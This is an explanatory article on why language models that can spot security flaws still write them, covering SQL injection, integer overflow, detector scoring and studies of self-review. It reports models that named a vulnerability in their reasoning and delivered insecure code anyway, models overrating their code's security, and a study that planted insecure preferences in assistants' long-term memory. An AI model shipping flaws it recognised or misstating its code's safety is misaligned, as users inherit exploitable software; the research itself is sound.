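# The gap between recognizing insecure code and avoiding it in language models

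## What it means to recognize a security flaw and to avoid writing one

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of new software, and some of that code contains vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as reveal other people's data or let a stranger log in. Yet when someone asks about a piece of flawed code, the same models can often name the flaw and repair it. Researchers have documented this mismatch since early 2023. It matters because the simple, obvious remedy of having the model check its code before delivering it only helps if the model can tell flawed code from sound code.

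Security specialists classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalog. One of its best-known entries, MITRE's *CWE-89*, covers SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command from text a user typed and fails to neutralize the characters that have special meaning in SQL.

### One login function, three requests

Here is a login check in Python with that flaw.

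```python
def log_in(db, name, password):
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
             + "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

For ordinary input it works. If alice types the right password, the function returns her row; if she types a wrong one, it returns nothing. Now suppose somebody types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the password box. The quote mark after the x closes the string early, and the database receives this:

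```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and `'a'='a'` is always true, so every row in the table matches. The function returns the first one, which may well be the administrator's. The usual fix is a parameterized query:

```python
def log_in(db, name, password):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"
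    return db.execute(query, (name, password)).fetchone()
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database gets the command and the two values separately, so whatever the user types stays data, and `x' OR 'a'='a` is just a wrong password. Both versions pass any ordinary test of a login function. Only a hostile input tells them apart. (Both also compare passwords in plain text, which is a different weakness, so the second version is safe against SQL injection and nothing more.)

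A user can ask a model for help with this function in three ways. In default generation, the user asks for a function that checks a name and password against the users table, without mentioning security. In detection, the user pastes in the finished function and asks whether it is safe; this is own-code review if the same model wrote it. In repair, the user asks the model to fix the function. Repair falls between writing and judging, because the model has to produce code again, but the word "fix" already implies that something is wrong.

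SQL injection is a clear example but not a typical one, because current models mostly avoid it. They passed 83% of the SQL injection tasks in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) found that models almost always parameterize database queries, while a substantial fraction of human answers build them by joining strings. However, *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) counted 51 cases of SQL injection in generated code. The failure rate across all types of flaw is also higher than this example suggests. In the experiments of Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, 24–60% of working programs from open-weight models failed a security test, compared with 6–8% for two frontier models.

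### Writing a program and judging one

A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few symbols. Given the request *x* and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps:

p(c₁ … cₙ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(cₙ | x, c₁ … cₙ₋₁)

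In the login function, one or two tokens introduce the flaw. After `WHERE name = `, the model can write a question mark or a quote mark. The quote mark opens a concatenated string, and the natural way to finish the line is then to keep concatenating. The generation procedure doesn't go back and change the quote mark.

At that step, the model also has no complete program to judge. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, points out that half-written code that has not sanitized its input may still do so later, so its security is undecided. Rahman and colleagues argue that a model cannot review code while writing it. This claim is a little too strong for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since they can draft a function in that reasoning and review it. But a default request gives them no particular reason to look for flaws.

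Many flaws are also hard to trace to a single token because they are omissions. If a model hashes passwords with plain SHA-256 and no salt (a random value that makes equal passwords produce different hashes), every token on the line is fine. The model's uncertainty doesn't help much in spotting flaws either. Across 12 code generators, Rahman and colleagues found that for 86% of the insecure working programs, every other program the same model wrote for the same task at the same settings was also insecure. The figure is rough because there were only a few samples per task, but it does not look as though the models were splitting their probability between a safe and an unsafe version.

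Judging works differently. The whole function is now part of the input, and the answer can be a single token. Rahman and colleagues ask whether the code contains a security vulnerability, Yes or No, and read off

v = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

as the model's degree of belief that it does. Compared with default generation, two things have changed at once. The model's output now depends on the finished code, including the line that joins the strings. It also depends on a prompt that contains the words "security vulnerability". Either change could account for a better performance, and much of the difficulty in studying the gap comes from separating them.

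### How to score a detector

If a set of 100 programs contains 20 vulnerable ones, its base rate, the share of programs that are vulnerable, is 20%. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of secure programs that it does not flag. Here is how three detectors perform on this set.

| Detector | Flags among 20 vulnerable | Flags among 80 secure | Recall | Specificity | Correct flags |
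|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decent one | 15 | 8 | 75% | 90% | 65% |
| Always answers "vulnerable" | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Flips a coin | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 20% |

A detector that always answers "vulnerable" has perfect recall but is useless, because it flags both the login query built by joining strings and the parameterized one. A quick check for this problem is to add recall and specificity. A detector that ignores the code and flags a fraction *q* of all programs has recall *q* and specificity 1 − *q*, so the sum is 100% whatever *q* is. Only the amount above 100% reflects any ability to tell vulnerable programs from safe ones.

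This failure has occurred in practice. In a 2023 analysis reported in *Navigating (in)security of AI-generated code*, Ambati, Ridley and colleagues had Google's assistant Bard (now Gemini) assess 244 Python programs it had written. Bard called all 244 insecure, while analysis tools, backed by a manual check, had confirmed flaws in 10. The published table correctly gives Bard a detection rate of 100%, but its specificity was zero. The manual check covered only programs that a tool had flagged, so a few of the other 234 may have had real flaws, but surely not all.

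A much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the opposite weakness. In the evaluation by Rahman and colleagues, it flagged only 21% of the insecure programs, with false alarms on 12% of the secure ones. Its recall and specificity add up to 109%, only slightly above the 100% expected from random guessing. This is partly because some of the tests enforce limits that the task description never states and that no one could guess from reading the code.

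The base rate decides what a flag is worth. Suppose the decent detector from the table now faces 1,000 programs of which 20 are vulnerable. It still catches 15, but it also flags 98 of the 980 secure programs, so only 13% of its flags are correct instead of 65%. The detector is exactly as good as before. In general, with recall *r*, specificity *s* and base rate *b*:

share of correct flags = r·b / (r·b + (1 − s)(1 − b))

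All of these numbers depend on an oracle, which is whatever a study uses to decide which programs are vulnerable. It can be a static analyzer (a tool that scans code for known bad patterns without running it), a test that attacks the program, a human expert or another model. Oracles disagree, sometimes widely. Of the 631 C programs that ChatGPT wrote for Ambati and colleagues, one analyzer flagged 630 and another flagged 8. Rahman and colleagues compared analyzers with executed security tests. The analyzers raised a matching warning on 15% of the programs that failed the tests and 12% of those that passed.

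Attack tests are a better way to judge whether code is secure than analyzers are. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a clean analyzer report depends partly on the analyzer, whereas a blocked attack is a fact about the code. But a blocked attack shows only that the code resists that attack. For example, the parameterized login function passes a test with the injection string even though it uses plain-text passwords. A reviewing model that called this function vulnerable because of the passwords would be right, but its answer would be scored as a false alarm.

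### ChatGPT and its own code in 2023

Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of the mismatch in *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* They asked ChatGPT, which then ran on a GPT-3.5 model, for 21 small programs in five languages. Each task was prone to a particular weakness, and the researchers never asked for secure code because they wanted to imitate a novice. They then usually gave ChatGPT an input that triggered the flaw and asked what caused the behavior; otherwise they asked about a specific weakness by name. Finally, they requested a more secure version.

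Five of the 21 programs were secure from the start, and ChatGPT repaired 7 of the other 16. One repaired program, a Python script, saved user input to an SQL database with no protection. After the researchers tried a textbook injection string, ChatGPT identified the flaw and rewrote the script with prepared statements, a form of parameterized query. Another program stored passwords unhashed. When the researchers asked whether this met best practice, ChatGPT said it did not and switched to bcrypt, a proper password-hashing function, though the new version apparently still allowed SQL injection. Khoury and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT "knowingly produces vulnerable code" in such a case.

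The word "knowingly" is too strong for this experiment, because most of the recognition came after a strong hint. A user who pastes in an attack string and asks why the program misbehaves has already done much of the detecting. Without the hint the results were worse. When the researchers asked whether a program that processed zip archives was secure, ChatGPT said it was, and it acknowledged the two standard zip attacks only when they named them. It also wrongly confirmed a denial-of-service weakness they asked about in a utility that strips backslashes, which was probably safe. The study covered 21 programs and a model long since superseded, and it relied on the researchers' own judgment of which programs were secure. It established that a model can recognize a flaw it failed to avoid, but it did not measure recall or specificity, so it could not establish how large the mismatch is.

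In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported a similar mismatch outside security. ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15, and GPT-4's answers agreed with its own checks of them only 76% of the time. They also had to design around the problem that a validator that approves every answer scores perfect consistency, which is similar to the problem of a detector that labels all code "vulnerable".

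### Four readings of the gap

If a model writes the joined login query on request and then calls it vulnerable in a fresh session, there are at least four explanations, which require different remedies.

The model may have no usable grasp of SQL injection and have reached its verdict by luck or habit, in which case the remedy would be more training on security. This looks weak as a general account of current models. Patir and colleagues wrote 6,382 questions from two public catalogs of secure-coding rules, and all four systems they tested averaged at least 86% on each catalog. Yet on a set of short coding tasks, only 41% of the programs from one of those systems, Qwen2.5-14B, and 61% from another, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, worked and resisted attack. Some of that shortfall is due to ordinary bugs, since 31% of Qwen's programs did not work. The high scores also do not show that a model could spot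 the flaw, because answering questions about a written rule is easier than seeing that it applies to the code at hand.

Alternatively, a model may know about a flaw but not use that knowledge when writing code. Rahman and colleagues hold this view, at least for capable models. If they are right, the model should flag the joined query, leave the parameterized one alone and name the right flaw, all without a hint. Better prompts or a review step could then close much of the gap. Patir and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. A model may not connect a rule it can recite with the task, or it may make the connection but apply the rule badly, for instance by putting a check in the wrong place. A reminder should help with the first kind but may do little for the second.

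The wording of the question may also lead a model to report a flaw. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 benign counterparts. In one comparison, changing only the task, from verifying that the code follows secure-coding guidelines to identifying potential violations of them, raised recall by about 20 points on average and false alarms by about 18. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, false alarms rose more than recall. Across all the wording changes, the share of flags that were correct stayed near 50%, which is what a detector that always answers "vulnerable" would get on this half-vulnerable set. Real C functions are much harder to assess than a three-line login check, so the near-chance result should not carry over to every flaw, though the effect of the wording might.

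A model can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. When a change of context led GPT-5.2 to switch its verdict on nine flawed functions from safe to vulnerable, it named the actual flaw in only two. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported a use-after-free error, where a program uses memory it has already released, but attributed it to a function that does not release the memory. Counting such verdicts as recognition overstates how well models recognize insecure code.

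Finally, the gap may come from the tests. If a study measures detection on one set of programs and generation on another, the two scores can differ because one set is harder. *GenSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) uses separate test sets for spotting weaknesses while generating server-configuration scripts and while inspecting them, so its two scores do not give a clean measure of the gap. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the choice of task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model only 6%. Veracode found that the same models passed 83% of SQL injection tasks but only 15% of tasks on cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page. If a study tested detection mostly on SQL injection and generation mostly on cross-site scripting, it could show a large gap even in a model that had none.

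More than one of these explanations can be true of a single model. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT's failure to hash passwords looks like a failure to use knowledge it had, since it produced the right fix as soon as the topic came up. Its false alarm over backslashes looks like a response to a leading question. When ChatGPT tried to repair a C++ program that joined two strings without checking their sizes, it added a size check that contained an integer overflow, which looks more like missing knowledge.

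## Experiments in which a model reviews code it wrote

Khoury and colleagues left open how often a model recognizes a flaw it has just written. The direct way to find out is to take programs a model wrote, use an oracle to identify the vulnerable ones, return them to the same model in a fresh session, and count how many it flags. Researchers who did this in 2026 got fairly high counts, but their experiments were weakened by mostly leaving out the secure programs.

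### Eighty-nine flawed programs

Blain and Noiseux (2026) found in *Broken by Default* that models wrote vulnerable code 55.8% of the time. When the models reviewed their own vulnerable code, they recognized it as vulnerable 78.7% of the time.

The 55.8% comes from 500 requests for code, 100 in each of five areas: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography, and the handling of input such as SQL and file paths. The requests are ordinary, such as one for a C function that reads a given number of integers from an open file into a new array. Seven models each answered all 500, producing 3,500 programs, and an analyzer called COBALT flagged between 48.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 62.4% (GPT-4o) of each model's output. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography. Since Blain and Noiseux chose areas where mistakes are dangerous, 55.8% is not an estimate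 for everyday code.

COBALT first searches a program for suspicious patterns, such as a memory allocation with an unchecked size. Where it can, it then writes the condition for a flaw as a formula and uses a solver, Z3, to look for values that make the formula true. If Z3 finds such values, called a witness, COBALT reports the flaw as proven. Z3 found witnesses for 1,055 of the 3,500 programs. COBALT flagged about 900 others based on patterns alone.

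The review test used an earlier, much smaller collection of 250 programs, which five models wrote from 50 prompts. COBALT had flagged 162 of these, 90 of them with a witness. Each model was asked to review its own programs among those 90 for security vulnerabilities. One request timed out, and the models flagged 70 of the remaining 89 programs.

| Model | Own proven flaws it flagged | Vulnerable programs, default prompt | Vulnerable programs, security prompt |
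|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 66% | 58% |
| All five | 70 of 89 | 64.8% | 60.8% |

With fewer than 20 programs per model, one answer changes a score by more than five percentage points, so the ranking is unreliable. Several of these models also date from 2024.

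Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge to identify these flaws but fail to apply it when they write. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because all 89 programs were vulnerable and it therefore measured only recall. A reviewer that calls every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89, and Mistral Large's 17 out of 17 is what such a reviewer would get. COBALT had found nothing wrong with 88 of the 250 programs, which could have served as a control group. If the models had also flagged 69 of those 88, their recall and specificity would have added up to about 100%, as expected of a reviewer that ignores the code.

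Model reviewers sometimes flag a large share of correct code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model that checked scientific programs for ordinary errors flagged 87.7% of the defective ones and 68.7% of the correct ones. Reframing the task lowered these rates to 72.8% and 36.0%. Kahn and Hastings (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, where the coding agent Claude Code reviewed nine automation scripts written by other models (ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini). They told it to list no more than five issues per script, and it listed exactly five for each, 45 in all. They took this to mean that every script was exploitable, but a reviewer that always listed the maximum would also report 45 issues.

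The 55.8% and 78.7% figures are not directly comparable. The first is the share of all programs that were vulnerable, across seven models and 500 prompts. The second is the share of vulnerable programs that the models flagged in review, across five models and 50 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in the smaller group of models but not the larger one. On the 50 prompts, 64.8% of programs were vulnerable. Before review, 36% of the 250 programs in the smaller set had a proven flaw, and if every flag led to a correct fix, about 8% would still have one. That would be a big improvement, but nobody knows how many sound programs the models would have changed unnecessarily.

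Blain and Noiseux also have a conflict of interest, because they founded Cobalt AI, which shares its name with the analyzer, and they conclude that solver-based checking of this kind should be mandatory for security-critical code. Their prompts and results are public, so others can check them.

### What the solver proved

Most of the proven flaws concern integer overflow, and the typical example is one line of C:

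```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The program asks for enough memory to hold *n* integers of 4 bytes each. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, it needs 2³² + 4 bytes. On a 32-bit machine, the size can be at most 2³² − 1, so the result wraps around to 4. The program gets room for only one integer and writes the second outside the allocated memory. An attacker who can choose *n* and supply the data can use this to corrupt the program.

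On a 64-bit machine, which is what nearly all servers and laptops are now, the same multiplication gives 4,294,967,300 exactly. The program asks for about 4 gigabytes and either gets them or gets an error. If *n* is an ordinary 32-bit integer, no positive value makes the product wrap. (If *n* is itself a 64-bit number, the problem comes back at 2⁶² + 1.)

COBALT's formula treats *n* as a 32-bit number, and Z3 checks whether *n* times the element size can come out smaller than *n*. It can, for example when *n* is 2³⁰ + 1. "Proven" therefore means that the multiplication can wrap at a width of 32 bits. The proof doesn't establish that the program will run on a 32-bit machine, that an outsider can choose *n*, or that the calling code lets such a value through. Of the 90 proven flaws in the smaller collection, 22 are in Python programs. Python's ordinary integers grow as needed and never wrap,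 and Blain and Noiseux spell out only the overflow formula, so it is unclear what Z3 proved about those 22.

Seven of COBALT's 1,055 findings were tested by building an attack for each and running it against the code, and six of the attacks worked. Four caused memory faults, though one of these was just a request for too large a block of memory. The other two cracked a password hash and used SQL injection to extract every record from a test database. The seventh tried to write outside a folder using a zip archive, and Python blocked it. This confirms that COBALT finds real flaws, but the share of the 1,055 that are real can't be estimated from seven hand-picked cases.

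Blain and Noiseux also ran six standard analysis tools on the smaller collection. Semgrep and Bandit, which match code against known bad patterns, flagged 19 of the 250 programs between them. CodeQL, which mostly traces untrusted data through a program, flagged none of the 90 with a witness. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the tools are missing vulnerabilities, which is partly right, since a missing overflow check is hard to match with a pattern. But CodeQL's overflow rules generally require a path from untrusted input to the calculation, and a lone function that receives *n* as a parameter has no such path. The results therefore differ in part because the tools and COBALT use different definitions of a vulnerability.

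In the review test, a model that answered "this is fine on a 64-bit server" would have counted as missing the flaw, so some of the 19 misses may have been correct answers. Some of the 70 hits may also not have identified the overflow, because Blain and Noiseux don't say whether a review had to mention it or could count as a hit for criticizing something else.

The last two columns of the table show a further experiment, in which Blain and Noiseux repeated the 50 prompts with an added instruction to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and produce production-ready code. The vulnerable share fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten programs out of 250, and memory allocation hardly improved. This is strange if the models can spot the overflow on review, since the instruction told them what to guard against. Blain and Noiseux's explanation is that the models learned from public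 C code, which rarely has overflow checks. The models may also have added some protection that COBALT missed. For example, a function that rejects any *n* above 10,000 is safe but doesn't contain the textbook overflow check.

### The same question with secure programs included

In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) found that models "perform very poorly" at detecting flaws in generated code, including code they wrote themselves.

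Researchers rewrote 100 beginner-level programming exercises for C and gave them to four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 7B, Llama 3 in two sizes, and Mixtral. They kept the 89 exercises for which every model's program compiled, which left 356 programs. Infer, a static analyzer from Meta, reported 44 vulnerabilities in 28 of the programs, and the researchers rejected five of these reports after checking by hand. The most common type was the null dereference, in which a program uses a pointer that points to nothing.

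Each model then judged every program four times, once for each type of flaw that Infer had found. Each prompt named and described one type, and the model had to answer yes or no. The right answer was yes for only 25 of each model's 1,424 questions. The table below covers the quarter of the questions in which a model judged its own programs. The specificity values are approximate and are derived from the published accuracy.

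| Model | Own flaws flagged | Accuracy | Specificity | Recall + specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 of 4 | 27% | 26% | 101% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 4 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 6 | 98% | 99% | 116% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 of 11 | 83% | 84% | 148% |

Gemma answered yes to almost everything and Llama 3 8B answered no to almost everything, both when asked whether a program was flawed and, in a separate test, whether it solved its task correctly. Gemma therefore approved nearly all the programs as correct and also reported most of them as flawed, so its answers had little to do with the code. If Dolcetti and colleagues had tested only flawed programs, as Blain and Noiseux did, Gemma would have looked like the best reviewer, since it flagged 23 of the 25 flaws across all four models' code.

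Mixtral did better than the overall verdict suggests. Only about one in eight of its flags on its own code was correct, but the right answer was yes for only about 3% of the questions, and at that base rate even a decent detector raises mostly false alarms. Its total of 148% does suggest some ability, but the sample contained only eleven flaws. Null dereferences were also the most common flaw, so a model could score above 100% without reading any code by answering yes to every null-dereference question and no to questions about the other three types.

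The two studies also differ in nearly every other respect. Dolcetti and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models. Their prompts said the code must be safe, so the flaws they collected occurred despite that instruction, not under default generation. They asked about one named type of flaw at a time, while Blain and Noiseux asked for an open-ended review. They determined which code was vulnerable using a conventional analyzer and a manual check. Their exercises rarely produced vulnerable code, whereas COBALT flagged most of the programs in the 50-prompt collection. Any of these differences could explain part of the disagreement, but the missing secure programs are enough to make a useless reviewer score well.

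The Venice data also suggest that it doesn't matter whether the code under review is the model's own. The four models flagged 11 of the 25 flaws in their own programs (44%) and 32 of the 75 in the other models' programs (43%). The reviewers weren't told which model had written each program. *Security of LLM-generated Code*, which compared seven coding tools, hints at the same result. CodeQL found no instances of six of the weaknesses under study, so the researchers used GPT-4o, itself one of the seven tools, to look for those. It reported 60 flaws in its own 81 programs, within the range of 53 to 69 that it reported for each of the other tools, though no second oracle confirmed these findings.

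When Dolcetti and colleagues gave the models Infer's report, which listed the type and line of each flaw, the models repaired as many as 89% of the vulnerabilities. So a model that can't find a flaw may still be able to fix it once a tool has identified it.

### How sure models are of their own code

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 Python programs for 100 security-critical tasks. In a separate request, each model then estimated the probability that its program was secure, instead of judging whether it was vulnerable. The researchers ran functional tests and attacks on all the programs, so this sample included the secure ones.

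The models were far too confident. On average, GPT-4o-mini rated its programs about 60% likely to pass, but only about 14% did. The study uses the term False Trust for an insecure program that gets a score of 0.8 or higher. By its main measure, this applied to 33.9% of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 17.5% of Gemini's and 38.3% of Qwen's. In a second experiment, the models wrote patches for known vulnerabilities in real projects, and False Trust rose above 70% for all three.

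These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. The model was told to assume that the program passes its functional tests, but the scoring counted every broken program as insecure. A program that crashes harmlessly on startup would therefore count as misplaced trust even if the model's security judgment was sound. Elsewhere the same paper gives a figure of 16.9% for GPT-4o-mini, half the main one, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, such confidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that models reliably know when their code is vulnerable. The wording of the requests may partly explain the contrast with the 78.7%, since asking a model to find vulnerabilities suggests that there are some, while asking it to rate how secure the code is suggests the reverse.

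### Flaws that the model mentions and delivers anyway

In the experiments described so far, the model reviewed its code in response to a question, which might have prompted the answer. Evidence that a model recognizes a flaw is clearer when it points out the flaw while writing the code.

Researchers can read everything an open-weight reasoning model writes before its answer, which often includes a full draft of the code. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 173 coding tasks. The models produced 888 working programs, of which 324 failed a security test. In at least 45 of the 564 secure cases, the model drafted vulnerable code and later repaired it in its reasoning, without any help. The models delivered about seven insecure programs for each one they repaired this way.

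In one failure, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a subdomain that the user supplies. Early in its reasoning, it listed `#` and `?` as characters that would make the subdomain invalid, but the check it then drafted looks only for slashes and empty text. It reread the draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it. If a user enters `evil.com#`, the program contacts evil.com, because everything after the `#` no longer counts as part of the host name.

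Han and colleagues then tried a stronger prompt on two of the models, using only tasks on which the model had delivered insecure code at least once. They told the model that the code would run in production under strict security requirements and that it should reread its draft and fix any weaknesses. Most runs delivered secure, working code, though 187 of 765 still delivered code that worked but was insecure. The researchers read the reasoning in all 187 and found that in 72% the model had identified the potential vulnerability and delivered insecure code anyway. Sometimes it argued that the user hadn't asked for the protection, or that another part of the system would handle it. In other runs it only partly fixed the vulnerability, for example by blocking private network addresses but still following redirects to them. In the remaining 28%, the model addressed unrelated risks and missed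 the flaw.

Han and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that a model can recognize a flaw and still fail to avoid it, because the model named the flaw with no hint about its type. But the 72% is a share of the failures, so it leaves out the runs in which the model noticed the flaw and fixed it. It also combines cases in which the model noticed the flaw and didn't try to fix it with cases in which it only partly fixed it, and a partial fix may mean that the model doesn't fully understand the attack.

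Models sometimes warn the user about insecure code they write. The seven tools in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, which ran on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, wrote insecure programs with comments like "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Many programs for Flask, a Python framework for web applications, switched on its debug mode, which can let outsiders run their own code on the server. In some cases, a comment on the same line told the developer to turn it off for production. The researchers take such comments as a sign that the model was "aware" of the problem. That may be true of some comments, but the debug comment is so common in tutorials that a model could reproduce it along with the line of code without assessing the program. The researchers' recommendation to leave debug mode off by default and add a comment on how to turn it on makes sense either way.

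*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models warn about vulnerable code they write. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 300 programs for 100 Python tasks, and a little over half were vulnerable. Two annotators looked for an explicit warning in the comments or the accompanying explanation, and found one for 22.0% of ChatGPT's vulnerable programs and 13.9% of Gemini's.

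Chen and colleagues then used the assistants' long-term memory, which keeps a user's preferences between sessions, to store a preference for the insecure method "for ease of debugging". The share of vulnerable programs rose to 64.0% for ChatGPT and 70.3% for Gemini, but warnings rose only to 27.6% and 15.2%. In one case ChatGPT wrote code that runs `eval` on text from a web request, which lets whoever sends the request execute code on the server. Below the code, it explained that this is dangerous and suggested `ast.literal_eval`, a safe function that would have required changing one line. When the same preference was in the user's prompt instead of memory, warnings rose to 67.4% for ChatGPT and 57.5% for Gemini.

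Not all of these are failures to use knowledge. When the user has a stored or stated preference for the insecure method, following it while pointing out the danger is a defensible response. The same is true of some tasks with no stored preference, such as one that tells the model to load data with pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. Gemini complied and added a warning. The share of vulnerable programs with no warning is more worrying, at 78% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini before any preference was introduced. The output for those programs doesn't show whether the model would have recognized the flaw if asked. Chen and colleagues counted warnings only on vulnerable programs, so a model that attached a security note to everything would have scored 100%.

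### Models of late 2026

Many of the models above are one or two generations old. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of models reviewing their own code, and it covers Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. Each model worked as a coding agent that could explore and edit a whole project. The researchers took five widely used C and C++ projects, removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory flaw, and had the agent rewrite it from a short description. They then built the project and ran an exploit for that flaw. If the exploit worked, they asked the agent to review its own implementation for bugs.

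On average, the agents identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. The researchers separately asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. If both averages cover the same programs, then in at least 46% of cases the agent both identified the flaw and attributed it to existing code. These explanations are the agents' after-the-fact accounts, so they are weaker evidence than the exploits.

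This is a better test than the one with 89 programs, because a working exploit proves that the flaw exists on the machine in question, and an agent got credit only if it identified the vulnerability it had introduced. However, the flaws are publicly known, so a model may have seen a report of the bug or its fix in training. The vulnerable programs also came from projects in which the surrounding code was insecure, so the result may not carry over to flaws that a model introduces on its own.

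The result also depends on the kind of flaw. Anyone who knows where to look can see a missing bounds check in C, but Rahman and colleagues found that every method of judging code did poorly on tasks whose security tests enforce requirements missing from the prompt.

Sun and colleagues, too, sent only vulnerable programs back for review. In the same experiment, the agents also wrote secure versions of this code, especially when the surrounding code was secure. Asking them to review those versions as well would have shown how often they report a bug that isn't there.

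## Benchmarks that score detection and generation separately

The CoV-Eval benchmark includes secure programs in its detection test, which the experiment by Sun and colleagues lacked. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) used it to test 20 models in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* and reported that almost all of them detect vulnerable code well and still write it. The models did write a lot of vulnerable code, but their high detection scores mostly reflect the makeup of the test set, so the results don't clearly demonstrate the gap.

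### Twenty models and four tasks

CoV-Eval builds on 54 unfinished programs, 25 in C and 29 in Python, from an earlier study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Comments in each program describe what the finished code should do, and completing the program risks introducing one of 18 types of weakness, such as SQL injection or integer overflow. The Copilot study had also collected 1,084 completions by OpenAI's Codex model and labeled 477 of them vulnerable.

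Mou and colleagues turned this material into four tasks. In completion, which is close to default generation, a model finishes the 54 programs and 270 more complex variants that GPT-4o wrote. In repair, it must fix the 477 vulnerable Codex programs, given the type of weakness in each. In detection, it must identify the vulnerable programs in a mix of the same 477 and 54 secure ones. In classification, it must also name the weakness.

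All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are history. Here are seven of them.

| Model | Secure completions | Repaired | Detection F1 | Detection recall | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 75.0% | 57.0% | 94.37% | 98.3% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.1% | 66.3% | 92.42% | 94.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 63.9% | 94.62% | 99.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 58.7% | 92.89% | 95.8% | 34.3% |
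| Qwen1.5-14B | 69.1% | 60.0% | 94.64% | 100% | 12.2% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 74.4% | 23.7% | 94.64% | 100% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9% | 56.6% | 55.59% | 39.6% | 16.2% |

A completion counts as secure if it lacks the weakness that its scenario makes likely. Mou and colleagues did not check whether the completions work, so a program that does nothing could count as secure.

ChatGLM3-6B, a small open-weight model, caught every vulnerable program and tied for the highest F1 score in the study, but these results look suspicious. It classified only 3.6% of the programs correctly, while picking at random among the 19 possible answers (18 weaknesses and "non-vulnerable") would get about 5%.

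### The score of a detector that flags everything

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that always answers "vulnerable" would flag all 531 programs in CoV-Eval and be right about 477 of them, for a precision of 89.8%. Its recall would be 100%, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.898 × 1 / 1.898, or 94.64%.

A program that always answers "vulnerable" would score slightly higher than GPT-4o, which scores 94.62%. ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen1.5-14B get exactly the same score as that program, and none of the 20 models exceeds it. GPT-4o's high score therefore doesn't show that it is an excellent detector.

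The published recall and F1 show how many secure programs each model flagged, because F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of vulnerable programs flagged, FN the number missed and FP the number of secure programs flagged. GPT-4o flagged 475 of the 477 vulnerable programs, so to get an F1 of 94.62% it must also have flagged 52 of the 54 secure programs. Its recall and specificity add up to only 103%, compared with an expected 100% for random guessing.

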